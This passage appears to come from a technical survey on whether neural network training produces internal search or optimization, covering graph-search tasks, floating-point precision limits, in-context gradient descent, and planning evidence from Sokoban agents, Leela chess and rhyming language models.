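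This share is the fraction of ordinary starting points from which training reached a working search procedure within a fixed amount of training. It comes close to measuring the size of a basin of attraction directly, which the experiments on volume couldn't do. The decline is what we would expect if the doubt were justified. However, some failed runs might have succeeded with more training, so the decline could mean either that the basin is smaller or that training takes longer to reach a basin of the same size.

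Making the models larger did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger models reached a plateau in the loss sooner, but Saparov and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how much training it needed to get past the plateau. Letting the models write out their search step by step made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled more as the graphs grew. These models were tiny compared with commercial ones, and the researchers allow that search might emerge at a much larger scale or with a different training method.

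### A task with one decision

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, designed a graph task that looks far easier. In a path-star graph, several separate arms lead out from a central starting point, and the goal is at the end of one. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. Its only real decision is which arm to take, which it could work out by tracing the edges back from the goal.

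Transformers and a recurrent model called Mamba learned to fit 200,000 training examples perfectly. The transformers included a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than picking an arm at random, which gives about 20% accuracy with 5 arms.

This happens because a language model normally trains to predict each point on the path after seeing the correct points before it. After the first step, it can find each next point by following the only arrow out of the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people around it. When they gave a trained model a randomly chosen first step, it almost always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there.

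Once the model has learned the shortcut, training rewards tracing the path back from the goal only at the first step. The model must get every link in the chain right to predict that step, so getting only some of them right doesn't improve its prediction, as with the product of three unknown inputs. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that, under certain assumptions, learning from the first step alone takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

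The network can express the solution. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, showed this for the type of transformer used in most language models. In a later paper, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that standard training failed even on graphs with only 9 points and a fresh supply of 100 million examples. But fairly small changes to the training were enough to make the task learnable:

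| Change to the training | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write the path from the goal back to the centre | Bachmann and Nagarajan | Large improvement, even for models trained from scratch |
| Hide all earlier points on the path | Bachmann and Nagarajan | Worked on some easier graphs; elsewhere, models mostly couldn't fit the training data |
| Hide or replace some earlier points | Frydenlund | Worked on small graphs |
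| Predict the order of all later points at each step | Frydenlund | Worked on small graphs |
| Use any point on the arm as the goal | Frydenlund | Worked on small graphs |
| Mix arms of different lengths | Frydenlund | Worked on small graphs |
| Train on branching trees, then test on path-star graphs | Frydenlund | Worked on small graphs for one type of tree |

Several of these changes leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Frydenlund argues that the successful changes all reward the model for solving parts of the problem. If the goal can be any point on the arm, some examples need only one link, others need two, and so on. The same kind of gradual path makes a staircase function easier to learn than a parity.

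One of Frydenlund's experiments casts doubt on whether choosing an arm is the hard part. Models had to begin by listing each arm's first point together with its end point. They learned to find both kinds of points but usually couldn't pair them correctly, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Pairing the points requires following arrows but not choosing between arms.

Path-star graphs are also linked to PARITY, because a parity problem can be written as choosing the first step in such a graph. Frydenlund had conjectured that the task was hard because the answer is sensitive to the single point that marks the goal. Later experiments gave little support for this. Giving the model several points on the correct arm should have reduced the sensitivity, but it worked less well than giving it one randomly chosen point. Frydenlund leaves the question open, because the extra points may also have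 made the training noisier.

### Which failures carry over to planning

The fragility that Hahn and Rofin describe arises when the answer depends on a large share of a long input. Most planning depends on much less of it. The best way through a city depends on the roads along a few competing routes, and closing a street across town rarely changes it. Moving one pawn by a square can turn a won chess position into a lost one, but the theorem applies only when average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input, and a few decisive details aren't enough for that.

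An all-or-nothing reward is a more plausible obstacle to planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest, but did not test, that a model trained on novels might learn to resolve a conflict from the backstory it has just read without ever learning to plan that backstory in advance. Frydenlund considers such a failure much less likely in complex tasks, because adding even slight variety to the path-star task made the task learnable. That seems right for tasks that mix easy and hard cases, though none of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous.

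Frydenlund also warns against treating graph search as a substitute for search in general. The points in these graphs are labeled at random, so a model can learn nothing from the labels and has to reconstruct every connection from a shuffled list. A real map contains cues, such as the direction of the goal, that make good decisions easier but also allow heuristics to succeed where the artificial graphs would force a model to search.

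The failure on ordinary random graphs is therefore the most likely to carry over to models trained on everyday text. That model had the same architecture as the successful one and as much data, but hardly any of its examples needed a long search. If everyday text is similar, with most words predictable from nearby cues and only a few requiring a plan, ordinary training could produce a model with shallow search and good heuristics, even if deeper search would lower its loss slightly. In the graph experiments, changing the examples fixed the problem without any change to gradient descent.

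## What floating-point numbers can and cannot hold

Limited precision is an obstacle if an internal optimizer needs more precise weights than a computer can store. Whether that can happen depends on how far apart the available numbers are and how narrow a valley training can settle into in the loss landscape.

### How the formats space their values

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. Some of its bits hold an exponent, which gives the rough size, and others hold a fraction, which gives the digits. There are as many available values between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles each time the size doubles. Small weights therefore have finer spacing than large ones.

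The traditional format for training is float32. Float16 and bfloat16 use half as many bits, but bfloat16 uses more of them for the exponent than float16 does, so it covers a wider range in coarser steps. Some recent training runs do most of their multiplication with 4-bit numbers.

| Format | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 | Gap near 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000000019 |
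| float16 | 10 | about 66,000 | 0.00098 | 0.000015 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0078 | 0.00012 |
| 4-bit | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | depends on a shared scale |

A weight that has to be right to one part in a million fits in float32 but not in the smaller formats.

The 4-bit format has only 15 values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To make it usable, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) divides the numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale. If the largest weight in a block is 0.06, the scale is 0.01, and the positive values available are 0.005, 0.01, 0.015, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06. A weight of 0.024 becomes 0.02, and a weight of 0.002 becomes zero.

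### How small updates vanish

Suppose a bfloat16 weight is 1 and each training step should raise it by 0.001. The nearest bfloat16 value to 1.001 is 1, so after a thousand steps the weight is still 1 instead of 2.

The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights, called the master weights, in float32. The optimizer adds its updates to the master weights, and the low-precision copy is used only for multiplication. In the example, the master weight reaches 1.004 after four steps, and the bfloat16 copy then rounds to 1.0078.

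Stochastic rounding is another remedy. Since 1.001 lies about 13% of the way from 1 to 1.0078, the computer rounds it up about 13% of the time and down otherwise. Each result is noisier than with ordinary rounding, but the average is correct, so small updates still add up over many steps.

Gradients can also vanish, because float16 rounds anything smaller than about 0.00000003 to zero. Engineers avoid this with loss scaling, which *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a standard feature of training software. The software multiplies the loss by a large number, such as 65,536, before it computes the gradients. A gradient of 0.00000001 then becomes 0.00066, which float16 can hold, and the software divides it by 65,536 before updating the weights. Training in bfloat16 doesn't need loss scaling, because the format has the same range as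 float32.

Master weights don't remove every effect of rounding. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program usually generates answers with a bfloat16 copy of the model while another updates the float32 master weights. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports that in a model with 1.7 billion weights, only 0.4–0.5% of the copy's weights changed at each step. The copy was 50 to 150 steps behind the master weights.

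In one test, a single update raised the model's score on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84% when it generated answers in float32. The bfloat16 copy still scored only 19% after three updates. One update is very unlikely to have taught the model logic, so it probably brought out an ability the model already had. But the test shows that changes too small for bfloat16 to register in most weights can together greatly change a model's behaviour. Rounding only delayed the change here, because the master weights kept accumulating the updates.

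### Why training usually rejects a narrow valley first

To settle in a narrow valley, gradient descent has to take steps small enough not to jump out of it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, derive the limit from a valley with the shape of a parabola. Let x be the distance from the bottom and let the extra loss be ½ax², where a is the curvature. The slope is then ax, and a step of size η changes the distance to

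x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

With η = 0.001 and a curvature of 500, each step halves the distance to the minimum. At a curvature of 1,500, each step overshoots to the other side but still ends up half as far away. At 2,500, each step lands 1.5 times as far away as before, so the model bounces out of the valley. The limit on curvature is 2/η, which is 2,000 here.

At a curvature of 2,000, moving √(2 × 0.01/2,000), or about 0.0032, away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.01. Just above a weight of 1, that distance covers about 26,500 float32 gaps but less than half of one bfloat16 gap. Near a weight of 0.02, a more typical size, the same distance covers about 26 bfloat16 gaps.

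As a valley narrowed, gradient descent would therefore become unable to settle in it long before float32 became too coarse to represent it. At the stability limit, the half-width for a loss rise of δ is √(δη). For this to equal the gap between adjacent float32 numbers near 1, the step size η would have to be about 1.4 × 10^−12, some 700 million times smaller than in the example. With bfloat16, however, gradient descent using float32 master weights could settle in a valley that the bfloat16 copy can't represent.

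This calculation covers one weight, but rounding moves all of them at once. If many weights near 0.02 each had their own valley with a curvature of 2,000, rounding them to bfloat16 would raise the loss by an average of about 0.0000012 per weight, so 8,000 of them would raise it by 0.01. In float32, the same rise would take more than 8 billion weights, even if they were near 1. Real networks seem to have few directions this steep. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier measurements, which mostly found a few large curvatures and many much smaller ones.

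### How real training moves the limit

The stability limit depends on the step size, η. Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks on all the data at every step, the curvature climbed until it reached 2/η and then hovered there. The loss became bumpy but kept falling over longer periods, a regime they call the edge of stability. When they cut the step size by a third, the curvature immediately began to rise again. In an image network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. The larger step size had therefore been keeping training out of narrower valleys, which training can enter when engineers reduce the step size towards the end of a run, as they commonly do. But a step size 100 times smaller makes the narrowest stable valley only 10 times narrower.

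Adam can enter even narrower valleys. It averages the gradients from recent steps and divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that, with common settings, Adam's limit on the curvature after this division is 38/η. The actual curvature can keep rising, because Adam shortens its steps where gradients are large.

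Suppose the typical gradient for one weight is 10 and η is 0.001. Adam's limit for that weight is then a curvature of 380,000, which gives a half-width of 0.00023. That half-width spans about 1,900 float32 gaps if the weight is near 1, but only about two bfloat16 gaps if the weight is near 0.02.

*Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that earlier work found that when SGD uses small random batches, its stability limit depends on the curvature along the gradients of the individual batches, not on the curvature of the full loss. Cai and colleagues found that the edge of stability was common in language models with up to 787 million weights, but disappeared when the step size or the batch size was small enough. In the runs where it disappeared, the stability limit can't be what kept the model out of narrow valleys.

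Higher precision can make training less stable. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) examines a tiny model in which high-precision arithmetic could make the loss diverge where lower precision let training settle at the edge of stability.

### When rounding stops learning

Rounding has stopped gradient descent from finding a general algorithm in at least one well-studied case. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on addition modulo 113, a standard task for studying grokking (delayed generalisation).

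The trouble arises in the softmax, the last calculation in the network, which turns each answer's score into a probability. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. In the usual implementation, the top answer contributes exactly 1 to this sum. If the only other answer has a score 17 points lower, it contributes about 0.00000004, and float32 rounds the total to 1. The top answer's computed probability is then exactly 1, and if that answer is correct, its loss and gradient are both zero.

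A network that already fits its training examples can keep lowering its loss by making all its scores larger, without changing any answer. Without a penalty on large weights, the scores in these experiments grew until rounding erased the gradients. Some networks had begun to generalise by then, and their progress stopped. This happened earlier in float32 than in float64, and earlier still in float16. When the networks trained on only 40% of the possible sums, they made no progress on the sums they hadn't seen, even in float64.

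Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, and the networks learned the general rule without any penalty on large weights. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports a different correction that gave 100% accuracy on new sums with the loss calculated in bfloat16, float32 or float64. The weights could hold the solution, but rounding had destroyed the gradient that led to it.

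In reinforcement learning, the program that generates answers and the one that computes gradients round differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same text even with identical weights. These differences build up over a long answer. Qi and colleagues tested the effect on 1,460 maths problems that a small model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. With bfloat16, a standard algorithm's accuracy peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another before collapsing. With float16, whose steps are eight times finer, training stayed stable and accuracy reached about 99%.

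Researchers dispute whether precision is the root cause. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that switching to float16 did not prevent collapse in their own tests, but a smaller step size did. They suspect that training moves the model into sharply curved regions that amplify small numerical differences. Both accounts may be partly right, since rounding could create the differences and curvature could then amplify them.

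Precision had much less effect on a finished model. Qi and colleagues tested their starting model on a hard mathematics contest, letting it write up to 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem. It scored 29.9% in bfloat16, 30.9% in float16 and 28.4% in float32.

### Training with four bits

Training in 4-bit numbers should fail badly if capable networks depend on finely tuned weights. NVIDIA trained a language model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, using 4-bit numbers for most of the large multiplications. Its loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit version's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, it scored 62.58% and the 8-bit version scored 62.62%. It averaged slightly higher than the 8-bit version in mathematics and about three points lower in coding. NVIDIA ran these exams in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, so the scores don't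 show how the model performs when it runs on 4-bit numbers.

Training loss is better evidence on that point, because the network computes it using the rounded numbers. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final training loss was less than 1.2% above bfloat16's for the model with 8 billion weights, and less than 0.81% above it for the model with 30 billion.

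These runs were only partly 4-bit. NVIDIA kept the master weights in float32. Most of the multiplication happens in the linear layers, and NVIDIA kept about 16% of those in bfloat16. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4-bit numbers in every linear layer, the smaller model's training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Whether this happens may depend on the design, because *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a run of about 4.5 trillion tokens that kept no first or last layers in higher precision, although it also used float32 master weights.

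A small rise in average loss could also hide serious damage to a rare skill. Suppose a model needs search to predict one word in 200. If its loss on those words starts at the average and then doubles, the overall average rises by only about 0.5%. A solution in a narrow valley may also survive training but fail when engineers compress the finished model. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that models trained towards flatter regions withstood compression and random changes to their weights better than others.

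### Whether search needs exact weights

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks can learn to run an optimization algorithm precisely. Each problem had 20 equations in five unknowns, and a network that ran gradient descent on those unknowns would be an internal optimizer. Ordinary gradient descent, run as a separate program, can solve such problems almost to the limit of float32 precision, with a squared error of around 10^−14.

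Transformers with up to 64 layers stalled at a squared error of around 10^−8, roughly a million times worse. On problems ten times larger in scale than those in training, a 12-layer transformer's error grew by a factor of 100 million, while gradient descent's hardly changed. The transformers had evidently not learned the real algorithm.

Float32 did not cause the transformers' failure. Liu and colleagues set the weights of a different type of network by hand so that it carried out gradient descent, and it reached an error of around 10^−13. Rounding errors did not build up much, even over 100 layers. Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' failure partly to softmax attention, because a single layer of it can't multiply two numbers exactly.

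The other cause was noise from small batches, which drowned out the gradient once the error was small. With ordinary training, the new type of network did no better than the transformers. With a less noisy method, it learned a single step of gradient descent to an error of 10^−13, and up to four steps at once to 10^−10. Liu and colleagues did not manage to train a network to solve the whole problem at once with this precision.

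Most planning probably needs far less accuracy than this. A squared error of 10^−8 corresponds to a typical error of 0.0001, which matters only if two options are almost equally good. If one plan is worth 0.8 and another 0.6, a network that misjudges each by 0.05 still picks the better one.

Methods that repeatedly improve an answer can correct their own rounding errors. Suppose a procedure looks for the number 3 by halving its distance from 3 at every step, and rounding adds an error of up to 0.01 each time. Each step also halves the errors left from earlier steps, so the total rounding error never exceeds 0.02. A running sum of 1,000 numbers with the same rounding error at each step could be off by as much as 10.

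This kind of correction doesn't help if the error is in the weights that define the goal or the step. If rounding changes the stored target from 3 to 2.98, the procedure will converge on 2.98. One of the networks that Liu and colleagues trained had learned a single step of gradient descent very precisely, but its answers eventually diverged when they applied that step repeatedly.

Rounding most threatens long calculations that magnify errors, such as predicting a chaotic system far ahead. If errors double at every step, an error of 0.01 exceeds 10,000 after 20 steps. More precise formats help only a little. Float32 has 16 more fraction bits than bfloat16, which allows just 16 more steps at that rate. The PARITY solutions that need a vanishing layer-normalisation constant are similarly delicate.

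## Search that training has produced inside networks

Researchers have found several candidates for internal optimizers inside trained networks. If any of them is an optimizer, then tiny basins, barriers and rounding do not always keep gradient descent away from such models. Saparov and colleagues found one candidate in a small transformer that searches graphs. Other candidates are transformers that fit lines to data, agents that solve box-pushing puzzles, a chess network and language models that write rhyming verse.

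Researchers can't tell from a network's outputs whether it searches, so they examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as a later move, from the activations. A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use the information, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes too.

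### How an attention layer can take a gradient step

A transformer can learn a new task from a few examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that attention layers do this by running gradient descent on a second, much smaller model that exists only in the activations.

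Suppose the input contains the (x, y) pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network has to predict y for x = 3. The small model is y = w × x, and w starts at 0. Its loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so the slope of the loss with respect to w is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10. One step with a step size of 0.1 raises w to 1.0, and the prediction for x = 3 becomes 3.0.

In an attention layer, each example supplies a key and a value, and the new input supplies a query. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then multiplies each value by its score and adds the results. Linear attention omits the softmax that standard attention applies to the scores. Suppose the layer's weights make the inputs 1 and 2 the keys and the answers 2 and 4 the values. The query 3 then gives scores of 3 and 6. The sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and a final scaling by 0.1 gives 3.0.

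The two results agree because they contain the same products in a different order:

0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 3 = 0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3))

Gradient descent adds up the examples first, which gives w, and then applies w to the query. Attention multiplies by the query first and never computes w at all. If w starts somewhere other than 0, the values have to be the errors left by the starting w instead of the raw answers. (The 2022 paper averages the squared errors over the examples, so it would need a step size of 0.2 for the same result.)

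The pairs follow the rule y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. One step gets only halfway there, but a second layer can take another. In the construction, the first layer also subtracts the small model's predictions from the examples, which turns the answers 2 and 4 into the remaining errors 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5, and a third layer brings it to 5.25.

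### What training did with these layers

This derivation shows only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that this does not establish whether training can find them.

von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on randomly generated tasks. Each task had its own hidden rule for combining ten input numbers, and the layer saw ten examples of it. After training, the layer had the same loss as one gradient step with the best possible step size. On inputs larger than those in training, both got worse in the same way.

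After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also approximately matched those of the construction, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. This is stronger evidence than equal scores, because averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces one that performs badly, as it did with the VGG-16 image classifiers.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour fitted a variant of gradient descent that also adjusts the inputs at each step, which makes the loss's curvature more even across directions. Nobody had programmed this variant into the networks.

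In those experiments, each example's input and answer were already joined into one unit. When they came separately, as they would in ordinary text, a two-layer network learned to join neighbouring items in its first layer and take one gradient step in its second. Training took about ten times as long, and its speed varied widely between random starts. The first layer became sensitive to neighbouring items just before performance jumped. This is a small case of parts that help mainly in combination, because joining the items is of little use without the gradient step, and the step can't work on unjoined items. Training still found both parts when the first layer used softmax attention, but failed when it used linear attention.

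A follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), tested whether transformers would learn the same thing from ordinary next-item prediction. Each training sequence had its own hidden rule that turned each item into the next, so a network could treat each pair of neighbouring items as a training example for that rule. Single linear layers again learned almost exactly one gradient step. In six-layer linear networks, a formula with 16 adjustable numbers per attention head could replace the usual 3,200 with almost no loss of performance.

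Standard seven-layer transformers with softmax attention were harder to decode. Probes predicted the next item better from each successive layer, as they should if every layer improves an estimate. As the sequences got longer, the networks' error fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. The researchers also replaced individual softmax layers with linear layers trained to copy their outputs. When the items had enough dimensions, the network worked nearly as well with any one layer replaced except the first, which does the joining.

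A network whose error curve matches that of gradient descent may still be using a different algorithm. The softmax transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on similar problems strayed far from gradient descent when the numbers were larger than in training. The evidence that a network uses gradient descent is strongest for the simplified linear networks, where the researchers could compare the weights directly.

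von Oswald and colleagues call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer. Learning algorithms do count as optimizers, but a single gradient step produces one candidate and compares it with nothing, and no part of the layer computes the squared error that the step reduces. The one-layer network therefore meets the strict definition in little more than name. A deep network comes closer, since each layer improves on the previous layer's estimate.

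The experiments show that training can reach these solutions from ordinary random starts, but the setup made that easy. A linear attention layer can only add up products of three numbers, taken from a value, a key and a query. A gradient step on a linear model has exactly that form, and the layer could implement few other methods. Storing answers would not have helped either, because every task had a new hidden rule.

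### Whether language models learn this way

Language models train on text written for other purposes, and little of it looks like a list of examples followed by a question. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that results from models trained on regression tasks offer little support for claims about language models.

They compared the construction with the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. In the construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that produce the keys and queries would be zero. The real matrices had far fewer entries close to zero. This is weaker evidence against the construction than it seems, because only certain products of the matrices have to match it, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product.

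Their second objection is that gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas LLaMA's predictions changed considerably when the researchers shuffled eight examples. They changed more than the predictions of models trained on the same examples with SGD or Adam, which process examples in sequence. This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis but not every version, because each item in a language model can draw only on what came before it. If several layers each took a gradient step, early and late examples would receive different corrections, and the order would matter.

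Shen and colleagues also trained LLaMA by gradient descent on the examples that it would otherwise have read in its input. They adjusted either the whole model or only one matrix in a middle or late layer. The predictions differed clearly from those of in-context learning and were usually less accurate. When classifying news articles by topic, the adjusted model got 42% right after training on eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. A likely explanation is that examples in the input mostly help the model recognise a task it already knows. The researchers couldn't check every part of the network for a hidden smaller model, so they describe the hypothesis as open.

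### Routes through a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train several networks to play the game. Their own design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), was built without a game simulator or a planning procedure. Its memory was laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each square's numbers depended mainly on those of its neighbours. Three layers updated the memory, and the whole stack ran three times before each move.

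| Network | Structure that the designers supplied | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Board-shaped memory, repeated computation | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Many convolutional layers, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | Convolutional layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulation of future moves | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM | Repeated computation, memory without a board layout | 5% | 74% |
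| ATreeC | Tree search | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Steps of a classical planning method | 12% | 56% |

All three networks with a built-in planning structure did worse than the plain convolutional network. ATreeC is closely related to TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues used as an example of a network with built-in search.

The DRC's results on medium-difficulty levels also improved by about 5% when Guez and colleagues gave it extra time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The LSTM's results didn't improve. The DRC was trained with four boxes, and its performance dropped by only 3.5% with seven. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour of this kind, so they left open whether the network was searching or had very good heuristics.

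In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a DRC's activations to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that a layer held for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself, so the network must have computed the information.

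These predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes took shape over several rounds of computation. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In some examples, a direct route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the direct route turned out to be impossible. When the agent had to wait five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the decoded routes became better predictions of what it later did.

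To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a longer one. They took the activity pattern that a probe had learned to classify as "never" and added it to the squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the longer route. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they added random patterns of about the same strength.

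| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Same, random patterns | Route of a box | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns often sent the agent the long way too, so the effect of the decoded plan is the difference between the columns. That difference is only about 25 percentage points for boxes in the first layer, but it is large elsewhere. The intervention specified only the start of the detour, and the network had to work out the rest, which suggests that it makes new plans when an old one becomes unavailable.

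Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own version of the network. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they reported that its activations contained a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and causally influenced them. They also found that the agent often walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more rounds of computation before it committed to a push. Training encouraged this because, in the reward scheme that Guez and colleagues used, each step loses the agent 0.01 points and solving a level earns it 10. Ten extra steps therefore raise the expected reward if they increase the chance of success by just over one percentage point.

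In *Pacing outside the box*, a forum post about this work, the researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer and describe levels where it normally begins with a greedy solution. An early version of their paper, *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), reports that extra thinking time makes such short-sighted actions less common.

In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as a partial account of the mechanism. They found that certain channels of the network's memory each stand for one direction. High activity at a square in the "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The connections between these channels encode how a push changes a box's position, and they can extend a route by one square each time the network runs. If a box will go right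 from one square, it will arrive at the next, so the route needs a direction there too.

This network comes closer to the strict definition than the other cases here. It builds candidate routes, its activations represent what the routes have to achieve, and the routes determine its actions. The evidence that it evaluates the routes is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the network replaces a bad route with a better one. No one has identified a score that the network gives to each route.

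The architecture helped a good deal. A memory laid out like the board suits a game in which each move affects only neighbouring squares, and repeating the same layers lets the network extend a route without separate layers for each step. The LSTM, which had the repetition but not the board-shaped memory, solved 74% of levels. However, Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which doesn't repeat its layers. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

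Guez and colleagues also found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels instead of 900,000 did worse, even on the levels they had practised. Networks usually do better on a small training set that they can memorise. The researchers attribute the result to the larger set having enough easy levels to prepare the agent for harder ones. Other search tasks became learnable through the same kind of gradual progression.

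Measurements during training are also consistent with planning having developed gradually. Bush and colleagues examined the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. The better a probe could read the agent's plans at a given stage, the more the agent gained from extra thinking time. Half-formed plans were evidently somewhat useful, so the agent could benefit before training had produced the whole planning procedure.

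### Looking ahead in chess

The network inside Leela Chess Zero plays well even without the program's tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network works out future moves within a single forward pass. They chose puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves.

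Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and replaced its activations for one square with those from a different run, then measured how much less likely the network was to choose the right move. Most squares matter little to any one puzzle, but patching the squares where pieces would land on later moves had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. Disabling parts of the attention layers gave further evidence that the network used information about these later moves.

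Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead along one line of play, but they didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they suggest one might call search. A player who sees a familiar pattern and recalls how it usually continues is also looking ahead without weighing alternatives. The researchers also couldn't describe the algorithm the network uses.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar internal mechanisms for different distances. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. He also found evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves. This brings Leela closer to an internal optimizer, but it doesn't show that the network rates those sequences and chooses the best one.

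Heuristics also seem to override look-ahead in some positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that the network "forgets", where the right move keeps only a small share of the probability. The paper attributes the errors to learned priors, which are general expectations about which moves are good, rather than to a failure of look-ahead itself. If so, the network's look-ahead only partly controls its behaviour.

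Leela's designers didn't build look-ahead into the network and weren't trying to show that it could emerge, so Leela's look-ahead is better evidence about ordinary training than the experiments on regression tasks. But the training did involve search. In AlphaZero's method, the network learns to predict the moves that tree search preferred, so every example rewards it for reproducing the results of looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues add that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

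### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models are trained on ordinary text, which nobody labels with the results of a search. But to write a good rhyming couplet, a model has to prepare for the end of the second line before it gets there. If the first line ends in "fright", the second could end in "night", but only if the preceding words lead up to it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes ahead.

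*What's the plan?* (2026) looked for the same ability in 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. It divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents the rhyme by the end of the first line. In backward planning, that representation influences the words in the middle of the second line so that the rhyme fits. The tests used 1,050 lines from ten rhyme families and 500 questions that each led towards one of 20 nouns. The study reports evidence of implicit planning across this range of models, and internal circuits similar to those in Haiku.

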